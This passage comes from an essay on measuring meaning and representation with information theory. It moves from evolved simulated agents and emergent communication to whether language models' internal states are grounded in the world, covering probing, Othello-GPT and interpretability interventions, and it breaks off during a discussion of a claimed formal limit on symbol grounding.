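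| What we scramble | Information left | Chance of reaching the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 100% |
| Whether there is an intruder | 2 bits | 100% |
| The intruder, and which room on the floor | 1 bit | 100% |
| Everything | 0 bits | 50% |

The robot has 1 bit of semantic information, which is about which floor its charger is on. Its information about the intruder counts as meaningless, even though the robot's purpose is to detect intruders. Flint's computer has no semantic information, either in the marks on its case or in its memory of where the object is. The memory doesn't count because the computer will keep running whether or not it finds the object.

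A longer period could change the result. If the owner scraps robots that miss burglars, the robot's survival over a year will depend on detecting them. But its symbol for an intruder would then get its meaning from the owner's scrapping policy, and would lose that meaning if the owner didn't replace robots that miss burglars.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose survival because they wanted the meaning of information to belong to the system itself. Economists and others value information by how much it helps a system achieve a goal, but an outside scientist usually assigns that goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist also chooses the measure of viability. They reply that viability applies to any physical system, that a system nearly always has to keep existing to achieve anything else, and that scientists may be able to derive the measure objectively from how the system and its environment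 behave.

These are good reasons for using survival to compare bacteria, hurricanes and rocks, but they are less persuasive for a robot. A robot may have to survive in order to catch burglars, but that doesn't make information about burglars useful for its survival. One could keep the scrambling method and measure the robot's performance at its job instead, which would be close to Harding's use criterion. The robot's information about burglars would then count, but the test would depend on a goal that came from the robot's designers or its training.

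Defining error in terms of survival is also doubtful. In a variant of the model with five places, the agent knows exactly where the food is but moves away from it. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but that information has negative value for its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative value as a form of misrepresentation, yet the agent is right about where the food is and only acts wrongly on that knowledge. Similarly, if a rescue robot correctly locates someone in a burning building and the fire destroys it as it gets them out, its information was bad for its survival but still accurate.

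## Measuring representation in simulated agents

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a simulated agent and in the world around it. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) used such records to measure how much information the internal states of evolving agents shared with their surroundings. Their measure is a form of mutual information that leaves out information already present in the agent's sensors.

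### Information beyond the sensors

Marstaller and colleagues use three variables. E is the state of the environment, S is the state of the agent's sensors, and M is the state of everything else inside the agent. (E is a variable here, not Armstrong's set of environments.) They define representation as

R = I(E;M|S) = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S),

which is the information that E and M share once S is known. They condition on the sensors because they follow the philosopher John Haugeland, who thought that a representation stands in for something the agent is not currently perceiving.

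Their example of a system with no representation is a digital camera. Its stored picture has very high mutual information with the scene, but the light-sensitive chip determines the picture completely, so H(M|S) and R are both zero. The greenhouse alarm also scores zero if we count the door's circuit as its sensor, although its state carries 0.71 bits about intruders. R measures something closer to memory than to recognition, since even a network that recognised horses perfectly in still pictures would score zero as long as the picture was still in front of it.

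The camera's score also depends on when we measure it. Suppose somebody takes a photograph of a room and then puts the lens cap on. The chip goes dark, but the picture on the memory card still carries information about the room. R is now positive, although nothing in the camera uses the picture.

### The falling blocks

The agents had to catch small blocks, two squares wide, and avoid large ones, four squares wide. An agent moved left or right along the bottom row of a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high, whose left and right edges were joined. One block fell at a time, moving down one square and sideways one square at each step. The agent caught the block if the two overlapped after 20 steps.

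The agent has four sensors that point straight up, two on each side of a blind spot two squares wide. A small block directly above the blind spot therefore looks the same as no block. Only three patterns of sensor activity identify a block's size for certain. To succeed, the agent has to compare what it senses at different times, work out the block's size and direction, and predict where it will land.

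The world can be in 1,600 states. Marstaller and colleagues reduced these to four bits that they thought would matter:

- whether any sensor is active
- whether the block is to the agent's left or right
- whether the block is small or large
- whether the block is moving left or right

The agents had one of two kinds of controller, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. One was an artificial neural network, in which each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a smooth curve. The other, called a Markov brain, had nodes that are either on or off, connected by logic gates. Each agent's genome, a string of numbers, specified the wiring and the gates or weights. Successful agents left more copies of their genomes in the next generation, with random mutations.

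Each kind of controller evolved in 200 runs, each with a population of 100, for 10,000 generations. Every agent faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction, so this is a rare case in which researchers list every environment and weight them equally.

| | Logic-gate networks | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a perfect score | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Best score | 80 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
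| Correlation between R and score at the end | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The correlation between R and performance is far too strong to be chance for the logic-gate networks, but it is indistinguishable from zero for the neural networks, so those with a higher R at the end did not do better. Marstaller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that R rises with performance in both kinds of network. They mean that both averages rose over the generations, which is true, but two quantities can rise together without either depending on the other.

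Marstaller and colleagues suggest that the neural networks had more difficulty forming memories. This may be true of the networks they evolved, but *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) reports a much smaller difference on a similar task. Out of 400 runs for each type, a perfect score was reached by 154 logic-gate networks, 130 recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs, and 64 LSTMs, which have a more elaborate memory.

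### What the agents represented, where and when

Marstaller and colleagues also calculated R for each of the four bits and each node separately. In one logic-gate network with a perfect score, some nodes mainly carried information about a single feature, while others carried information about several. These roles changed as the network evolved. The researchers could write out the exact logical rule for every working node, but the rules did not explain how the network solved the task. R still showed which features the nodes were related to.

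A node-by-node search can miss information, because two nodes together may carry more information about a feature than the sum of what each carries alone. Fear and disgust were such a pair in the earlier example of an agent that was cold. Finding the best symbol for a feature would require trying every combination of nodes, and Armstrong warned against choosing an internal variable by that kind of search.

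Hintze and colleagues measured how much a network mixes information about different features in the same nodes. For each node, they take the smaller figure from each pair of features and add up the results. A node that carries 0.2 bits about a block's direction, 0.5 about its location and 0.3 about its size scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, while a node that carries information about only one feature scores zero. By this measure, the logic-gate networks kept features most separate and the recurrent networks mixed them most. The logic-gate networks also coped best when some sensor readings were random. Hintze and colleagues think mixing makes a network fragile, but the line they draw through their results is based on the averages of only three types of network, which differ in many other ways.

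In the 2012 experiment, Marstaller and colleagues also tested whether internal states were about the present or the past. R was higher when they compared the agent's current internal state with the environment one step earlier, higher still at two steps, and lower again at three. They attribute the peak to the task, because an agent needs at least two steps to see which way a block is moving.

Part of the rise may have a simpler cause. The current state of the sensors determines whether any sensor is active now, so that bit can't add to R for the present. The same bit from two steps ago can add to R for the past, because the current state doesn't determine it. A block's size and direction can't explain the rise on their own, because they stay the same throughout its fall.

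A rule that says a state represents whichever feature it carries the most information about would imply that the agents' states represent the world as it was two steps ago. This is the problem of near and distant causes again, with distance measured in time. The agent has to be in the right place when the block lands, so it would be more natural to say that its states represent where the block is or will be.

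To see whether internal states influenced behaviour, Marstaller and colleagues measured the information that the sensors carry about what the motors do one step later. As the logic-gate networks evolved, this information first rose and then fell, while the part of the motors' activity that the sensors could not predict grew. Something inside the networks was increasingly driving the motors, but this does not show that it was the information R measures. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (2015), Schossau, Adami and Hintze acknowledge that an agent could represent a threat without responding to it, or do well using its sensors alone.

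### An observer's choice of features

The experimenters chose the four bits, and they admit that the choice reveals a bias about what matters. If the agents tracked something else, such as the number of steps left before the block landed, R would not detect it except where it was related to one of the four. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that information measured this way is meaningful to the investigator but may mean nothing to the agent. She also notes that R reached only about 0.6 bits. It could have reached at most 3, because the sensors already determine the first bit.

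Albantakis instead looks at how the parts of a system constrain one another. Her method puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how much each part's state narrows down the system's possible past and future states. Because the experimenter sets the states, the result reflects causes and not just correlations. She holds that the system counts as a single entity with a point of view only if its parts constrain one another in both directions. In a simpler version of the block task, 13 of 50 populations evolved a perfect score, 6 with feedback connections and 7 without.

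This leaves out external features, so an observer does not have to choose them. It can show that a node matters to the rest of the network, but not that the node represents the size of a block.

Choe (2019), in *Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer*, still ties a symbol's meaning to the world but tries to show how an agent could discover that meaning from inside. He imagines a person in a dark room with four light bulbs. Each bulb lights up when a camera outside is pointing at a line with a certain slope, but the person doesn't know this and can't learn it by watching the bulbs. He then gives the person a joystick that moves the camera. If the camera is on a line that slopes at 45°, one bulb stays lit when the joystick moves along that slope and goes out when it moves in any other direction. The movement that keeps the bulb lit has the same slope as the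 line, so the person can work out what the bulb indicates. Choe reports that a simple simulated agent learned to do this when rewarded for keeping its internal state unchanged.

The method works well for slopes, because a movement can have a slope too. It is harder to see what movement would match "intruder". Searle would add that the person in the room already understands what a direction is.

### When the internal state says nothing by itself

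R can also be high when M carries no information about E. Suppose a watchman signals to the owner of a greenhouse with a red or green flag. Each morning they toss a coin to decide which colour will mean "intruder", and the owner remembers the result. An intruder comes on half of all days, independently of the coin. Let E be whether there is an intruder, S the colour that the owner sees, and M the code in the owner's memory. Four cases are equally likely:

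| Intruder (E) | Flag (S) | Colour that means "intruder" (M) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | red | red |
| yes | green | green |
| no | red | green |
| no | green | red |

If we write 1 for an intruder, 1 for a red flag and 1 for the code in which green means "intruder", and 0 for the alternatives, then M combines E and S by "exclusive or" (xor), the rule used in the one-time pad.

Knowing the code alone does not help anyone guess whether there is an intruder, so I(E;M) = 0. But once we know the colour of the flag, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the code, and knowing whether there is an intruder removes all of it:

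R = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

By this measure the owner's memory represents the intruder perfectly, though it is more natural to say that it represents the code. Under Armstrong's definition, the memory and the flag together are a symbol for the intruder, but the memory alone is not. Schossau and colleagues explain R as what a brain knows about the world "with its eyes closed", but an owner with closed eyes can't see the flag and so knows nothing about the intruder.

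This could matter for the evolved agents. R equals I(E;M) minus a quantity that involves all three variables, and Hintze and colleagues report that this quantity is mostly negative. When it is negative, R is larger than I(E;M), the information that M alone carries about E. Some of the information R measures as representation must then exist only in M and the sensors combined, as in the flag example.

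One can defend R as a measure of how much an agent's memory adds to its senses. The owner's memory adds a great deal, and Marstaller and colleagues wanted to describe agents that interpret what they sense in light of what they remember. But to find out whether M itself is a symbol for E, we would also have to report I(E;M).

### States that vary continuously

The nodes of the neural networks could take any value between −1 and 1. To calculate R, Marstaller and colleagues recorded every value below zero as 0 and every other value as 1. Merging values can only reduce R, so the neural networks may have carried information that this method discarded, which could explain part of the gap between the two kinds of controller. Marstaller and colleagues argued that the method could not bias the result because the corrections for rounding cancel out when the steps are very small, but they used only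 two steps for the whole range.

Finer steps create another difficulty. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove that conditional mutual information is either zero or infinite for a wide class of systems where two continuous variables determine a third. In those systems, it can show whether information flows from one variable to another, but not how much.

Suppose an agent's memory holds an exact copy of a continuous quantity that its sensors no longer detect. If we read both to ten binary digits, their mutual information is about 10 bits, and if we read them to twenty, it is about 20. The result depends more on the precision we choose than on the agent. Bian and Bollt propose dividing the range into steps and comparing relative amounts of mutual information, which is reasonable as long as everyone uses the same steps.

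Patterson (2026), in *Quantifying Mechanical Intelligence in Legged Robots with Information Theory*, has to choose such a resolution to apply a similar measure to a robot's body. In one model, a single leg presses on the ground, W is the varying force from the ground, X is the position and speed of the leg's moving parts, and A is the command to the motor. I(W;X|A) is the information about the force that the leg's state adds to what the command already provides. It has the same form as R, with the command in place of the sensors.

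The leg's state and the command together carry more information about the force when a soft spring connects the motor to the joint. But when the connection is stiff, the leg's state adds more information beyond what the command provides. Patterson concludes that a stiff leg does more to control force by itself, without the controller's help. This is a claim about "mechanical intelligence", not about representation, and the measure applies even to legs that have no sensors or control at all. A high score means that a leg's movements depend on the ground, but we need some other reason to call them a representation of it.

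### Agents that send messages

In research on emergent communication, agents, like the two players in Skyrms's game, learn to use messages that have no meaning at the start. Researchers can measure whether a message carries information about what the speaker sees or will do, and whether it affects what the listener does. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls these positive signalling and positive listening, and shows that agents can have the first with almost none of the second.

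Pairs of agents played a game in which each agent saw a table of payoffs, sent a message, and then chose an action at the same time as the other. The agents never learned to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round. When the payoffs changed at random, the agents seemed to announce their next actions. The mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, known as speaker consistency, was clearly positive.

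Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages never arrived. Each listener received a random message instead. Speaker consistency hardly changed:

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Listener receives random messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

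The last two rows explain why. The same network produced both the messages and the actions. To choose well, it had to sort situations by the action they called for, so even an untrained message output that used this sorting produced messages that matched the actions. When the messages and actions came from separate networks, the match nearly disappeared. The messages were also of little use to the listeners, because a small trained model could predict the other agent's action almost as well from the payoffs alone.

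A message in this game passes Armstrong's test as a symbol for the speaker's next action. But the correlation is a by-product of how the network is built, so it does not show that the agents were communicating.

Lowe and colleagues show that the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's action can be zero even when the listener uses the message perfectly. Suppose the speaker truthfully announces which of two actions it will take, and the payoffs determine whether the listener should choose the same action or the other one. If both cases are equally common, the listener chooses each action half the time whatever the message is, so the mutual information is zero. Conditional on the payoffs, it is 1 bit. This is the xor case again, but here conditioning on a third variable gives the right answer, because we want to know whether the message makes a difference in a given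 situation.

To calculate their own measure, the causal influence of communication, they give the listener every possible message in turn in each game, keep everything else fixed, and record how the probabilities of its actions change. They then calculate the mutual information between message and action within that game, and average over many games. In the normally trained agents, changing the message made practically no difference in 89% of games with two actions, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight.

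Switching the channel off is a less reliable test. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so performance may drop even if the messages never contained anything useful. But the simplest form of the causal measure covers only the listener's next action, so it would miss a message that the listener remembers and uses later.

Other researchers have adopted the distinction, though not always the causal test. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats the warning that a receiver may ignore even very informative messages. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) uses the causal measure and finds that the listener responds strongly to messages. But *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by training a model to predict an agent's actions from the messages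 it received. This method could mistake a common cause for listening. If two agents see the same prey and both chase it, one agent's messages may predict the other's movements even if the other ignores them. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications and proposes a common set of terms, partly to prevent researchers from misusing established measures.

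Researchers can run a similar causal test inside a single agent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) divides the networks of simulated navigating agents into modules, which are groups of closely connected nodes, and interferes with one module at a time. In one network, interfering with the first module cut up-and-down movements by 91%, and interfering with the second cut left-and-right movements by 42%. In a version with moving obstacles, interference made the agents reach their goals less often but did not raise the share of actions that ended in failure, which suggests that it had not simply broken the network. But an agent that rarely moves up or down may have lost information about the goal's vertical position, or may still have it but be unable to act on it. To tell these apart, we would also have to measure what the module's states carry information about.

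## What the internal states of language models carry information about

The simulated agents could sense things other than messages, such as a falling block or a table of payoffs, but a language model trained only on text has no such input. It learns to predict the next word or part of a word, so any information its internal states carry about cats or cities must have come through what people wrote. This raises the question of whether text can ground a symbol at all.

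### An encyclopaedia in Linear A

In his 2020 post on symbol grounding, Armstrong imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone. The encyclopaedia contains far more information than the short text, but is almost useless to an English speaker who doesn't have that text. When people forgot the language, the encyclopaedia's symbols lost their connection to features of the world, but its entropy didn't change. The short text restores that connection.

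Armstrong compares the encyclopaedia with a random text of the same entropy. Some key might turn the random text into true statements about the world, but that key would have to contain all the information in those statements. A short key works for the encyclopaedia only because the encyclopaedia's author knew the world the reader lives in.

Suppose the watchman with red and green flags and the owner toss their coin once, then keep the same code for 1,000 days. Each day has an independent 50% chance of intruders. A stranger who finds the record of the flags but doesn't know the code can narrow the history to two possibilities: intruders came on exactly the red days, or on exactly the green days. Only 1 bit of uncertainty remains out of 1,000, so the record carries 999 bits about when intruders came. But for any particular day, the odds are still even. The stranger knows only which days were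 alike, and learning what happened on one day would reveal what happened on all the others. If the watchman and the owner had tossed the coin every morning, the record alone would carry no information about when intruders came, and the key would be 1,000 bits long.

Patterns in a text can sometimes reveal what its symbols mean. If intruders came on one day in ten, a stranger who read the record of flags and knew that intruders were rare would soon work out which colour meant "intruder". In Armstrong's example, an agent uses the words "gavagai" and "snark". If we suspect that "snark" means fur and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, then how often the agent expects snark where there is gavagai helps us choose between the two meanings. One reader of his post thought that a large enough encyclopaedia could be translated without a key, because nearly all the information needed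 is in the text and in the fact that it describes a shared world. This is plausible for a reader who already knows that world. But the stranger relied on knowing that intruders are rare, which the record of flags does not state, and a language model has to get such knowledge from text as well.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as observable marks and sounds, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent is usually about something outside language.

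In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that sort of thing. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

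They also give a simpler example. Suppose we train a model on English text and also give it a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. We then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. They admit that the test is unfair, but say that this is their point, since a system that had learned English could answer. They allow some exceptions, such as public collections of computer code that include tests pairing a program's inputs with its correct outputs. A learner equipped to recognise these tests would have some grounding in what programs do.

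Bender and Koller's prediction about the octopus's behaviour has held up less well than their claim about meaning. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" But Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give quite plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Bender and Koller could accept this without giving up their main claim. They had already considered programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, and concluded that if such programs became accurate enough, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

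Under Armstrong's 2018 definition, the octopus's internal state is a symbol for bears on A's island while the octopus is only listening, as long as A tells the truth. The state changes when A reports a bear, so anyone who could read it would learn that there is probably a bear on the island. The octopus still couldn't pick out a bear if it met one. Once it starts inventing B's replies, its messages about B's island no longer carry any information about that island.

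### What correlation leaves out

*The Vector Grounding Problem* is so titled because language models compute with vectors instead of the discrete symbols that Harnad discussed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this does not remove the difficulty. They distinguish five things that people call grounding: connecting the representation of "dog" to dogs, to sensory images of dogs, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed on in conversation, or to entries in a database. All except the first connect one representation to another, which needs grounding in turn. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only the first is relevant, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

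In a Brains Blog post about the final version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two requirements for connecting an internal state to the world. The state must carry information about something, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system. The second requirement provides a standard for when the state is in error, as in the teleological theories.

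They think that language models can meet the first requirement through text, because people who perceive and act in the world wrote it, just as humans can learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. For the second requirement, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. If this training rewards accurate answers, it preserves internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.

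This argument is weaker when human raters decide which answers to reward. If all the raters share a false belief, training favours states that match it. The raters' opinion is then a nearer cause of the reward than the fact is, so the problem of near and distant causes returns. The argument works better when something other than opinion determines success. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots whose training combines images, language and movements, and keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that work.

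They deny that a camera or a body is enough for grounding. Suppose an implant recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and someone trained a network to predict the recordings. The network would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but all its data would still come from other people. Harnad disagrees about what follows from such cases, and thinks that grounding requires direct interaction with the world. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he adds that a grounded system must interact with things as well as a person can, and he likens a robot equipped with a language model to a toddler with a dictionary.

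Because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding is at least partly testable, because researchers can measure the information in a model's internal states, though the measurement is less straightforward than it looks.

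### What a probe measures

Let T be a property of a word in a sentence, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb, and let R be the vector that a network computes for the word. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate I(T;R). As in Harding's test for information, the average loss of a probe q, written H_q(T|R), sets a lower limit:

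I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

A better probe gives an estimate closer to the true mutual information. Many researchers had preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network had already computed. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this distinction disappears when the aim is to measure mutual information, so one should always use the best probe available.

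They then show why mutual information is a poor guide to what a network has learned. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each sentence into a sequence of vectors. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors determine the sentence, so they carry exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. No layer of the network can add information, because of the data-processing inequality, which earlier showed that a thermostat can't carry more information about the room than about the wire. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, would carry just as much information as BERT if it also produced different vectors for every sentence.

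The result is also a problem for Armstrong's definition. Let x be the latitude of a city whose name appears in the text. The name determines the latitude, so any network that gives different names different vectors has the maximum possible information about x, even if its weights are random. A list of city names on paper has this information too. An observer who knew the vector could use an atlas to predict the latitude perfectly. The definition requires that knowing X allow "one" to predict x, but it doesn't specify whether that person may use an atlas.

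Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how much more information a probe extracts from the full vector than from the identity of the word alone. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave higher estimates than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, such as whether a word is the subject or object, the vectors did better in every language tested, but by at most 12%. Most of the information the probes found was therefore available from word identity alone. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a definition of how easy information is to extract before they can describe what the network contributes.

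### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. Suppose an army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power would break the code, but they don't help an army that can't break it. Xu and colleagues therefore specify a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is

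I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message about someone's plans doesn't increase its mutual information with those plans, but it lets an ordinary reader learn them. Usable information also depends on direction, because calculating Y from X can be much easier than calculating X from Y.

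A layer can make information usable without adding any. Suppose a small network's state contains two independent binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an intruder is present exactly when they differ. Together the digits carry 1 bit of information about the intruder. A logistic regression probe, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability, can't use that information. Its best prediction is 50% whatever the digits are, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer compares the digits and outputs 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the same probe can now use all of it.

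This restores the sense in which a network can discover something, but the observer must now choose V as well as x and E. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead limits how much data the reader has to learn from. For grounding, a natural choice of reader would be the rest of the network, since it has to use the state. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes usable information as measuring which aspects of a representation later models can exploit. But a later layer can leave usable information unused, so Harding's and Yetman's conditions on use remain a separate test.

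### A board inside a network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds of test on a small network called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs, and a move can turn over the opponent's discs. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated legal games. It received only the names of the squares, with no rules and no picture of a board. Its preferred move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. It did almost as well when the researchers excluded from its training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not merely memorised sequences.

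They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about a fifth of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best point in the network, but about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights. Mutual information would not show this contrast, because the list of moves determines the board and both networks could preserve the list.

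The linear probes failed because of the researchers' choice of x. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes work well when x is whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black. A disc is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if neither is true. Colour therefore combines two simpler features, just as the intruder combined the two digits. The network represented discs as "mine" or "yours", so probing for colour made the information look harder to extract than it was.

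Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the information that the probe had found. They changed the activations until the probe's output for one square was different, then let the network continue. If the network used that information, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. Its predictions contained about 0.1 errors on average when judged against the altered board, compared with about 2.7 without the change in activations. The method worked as well for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce.

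Othello-GPT therefore carries information about the board and uses it, but it is less clear whether the model is connected to the world. A computer generated the games and nobody ever played them, so "the board" is a summary of the moves in the input. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work on board games to support a more limited, tentative conclusion that, in domains with strict rules, predicting a sequence may be enough to select internal states that track whatever generated it.

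### Colours, cities and capitals

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried to connect GPT-3, a model trained only on text, to something outside ordinary language. They showed it a few examples that paired colour terms with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour, then tested it on colours that were not among the examples. It was right 34% of the time.

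GPT-3 could have seen these colour codes on web pages, so the researchers also rotated the whole colour space. This gave each term an unfamiliar code but kept the codes of similar colours similar. GPT-3 was right 36% of the time with the rotated codes, but only 13% of the time when the codes were scrambled so that similar colours no longer had similar codes. Memorised codes would not have helped in the rotated version, so the difference suggests that GPT-3 relied on how colours are related to one another.

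In effect, the examples were a short bilingual text, and the scrambled codes were like Armstrong's random text. Suppose 100 evenly spaced shades form a circle, and a model encodes the order of their names around it but not which name goes with which shade. There are 200 ways to match them, because the list of names can start at any of the 100 shades and run in either direction. A key of 7.6 bits picks out the right match. If the names were in random order, the key would need about 525 bits. A few examples can therefore ground many terms at once, provided the structure of the language follows that of the colours.

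The experiment shows that GPT-3 could use this structure in its answers, but it doesn't show which internal state carried it. The codes are also text, so a sceptic could say that the model had matched words with numbers rather than colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reports a similar result for directions. Patel and Pavlick made small grid worlds out of text characters, and GPT-3 could generalise from a few examples of terms such as "left" or "north" to new worlds and new terms, even after rotation, while smaller models could not.

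Other work examines models' internal states but not how the models use them. Liétard and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from the vectors of several language models. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. As the example of latitude showed, any model that distinguishes the names has this information in Shannon's sense. If a limited probe succeeded on cities it had not seen, that would show that the model has arranged the names according to where the cities are, but not that it uses this arrangement when somebody asks for directions.

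In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied both what information a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, carries in its internal states and whether it uses that information. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A group of internal features related to Texas became active between the mention of Dallas and the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated a group related to California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests that it used the state to find the capital rather than relying only on a learned association between Dallas and Austin.

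This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate state that carried information about which US state the city was in. The answer also changed in a way that fits what the features seemed to represent, which would be unlikely if the intervention had only damaged the network. However, the researchers found the features using a simplified replacement for the model, and said that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The test also can't show whether the features represent Texas or the way people write about Texas. Yetman takes no position on that question, but argues that representations of one kind or the other partly drive the behaviour of language models, which are therefore more than look-up tables.

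### Armstrong's forecast

Drawing on his encyclopaedia, Armstrong suspected in 2020 that the GPT series would not reach superhuman capability, because its symbols were almost certainly ungrounded. He reasoned that such a system might learn either a full physical model of humanity and its surroundings or a simplified model of how humans produce text. As long as the simplified model predicted text successfully, nothing would push the system towards the physical one, so it would stay near the best human performance.

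This looks wrong as a forecast about GPT models, since in 2026 the best of them outperform nearly everyone on many hard problems in mathematics and programming. It is harder to say what this implies about grounding, because current systems no longer learn only by predicting text. Many also train on images, and developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at a task. Developers also let systems search for information, run code and see the results. Armstrong had listed reinforcement learning and human rankings of outputs among the pressures that could push a system beyond the simplified model. The later successes don't show what a system could have learned to do from text alone.

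Othello-GPT gives a better reason to doubt his argument, because it was trained only to predict moves. It learned a model of the board, which is much simpler than a physical model of the players and predicts moves better than patterns in the names of squares do. There are many such intermediate models of the world, and text about bridges or diseases may favour some of them. A system could use them to combine what many people know without a complete physical theory of any of those people.

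Armstrong proposed training a model on all the physics papers up to 1904, perhaps leaving out those of Hendrik Lorentz, whose work came close to special relativity, to test whether it could produce special and general relativity. He would have been "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it had. The test wouldn't work with today's general models because their training data includes relativity. Someone would have to train a new model from scratch on old text and make sure that no later material had slipped in.

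Success would be impressive, but failure would reveal very little about grounding. The physicists of 1904 had eyes, hands and laboratories, and nearly all of them failed to produce relativity from the same papers. A model might also fail because those papers amount to far less text than language models usually need. One reader of Armstrong's post thought that a model could come to understand language as people do and still be unable to make such leaps. Another replied that grounding makes such leaps possible, and compared an ungrounded model to a student who has memorised the formulas of calculus but can't derive them. Both readers think the test would measure how well a system extends its knowledge to unfamiliar cases, but they disagree on whether grounding explains that ability.

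### A claimed proof that grounding is never complete

*A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (Liu, 2025) claims to show, through four proofs modelled on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no system can complete its own grounding from within and that no fixed algorithm can complete it either. If the proofs were correct, they would apply to any language model.

Liu represents a language as a set of symbols, each with a set of other symbols that define it. Some symbols may belong to a set G, whose members get their meaning from outside the language. A symbol is "groundable" if following its definition, then the definitions of the symbols in it, and so on, leads to at least one member of G. This requirement is very weak. If "zebra" means "horse with stripes" and only "stripes" is in G, "zebra" is still groundable.

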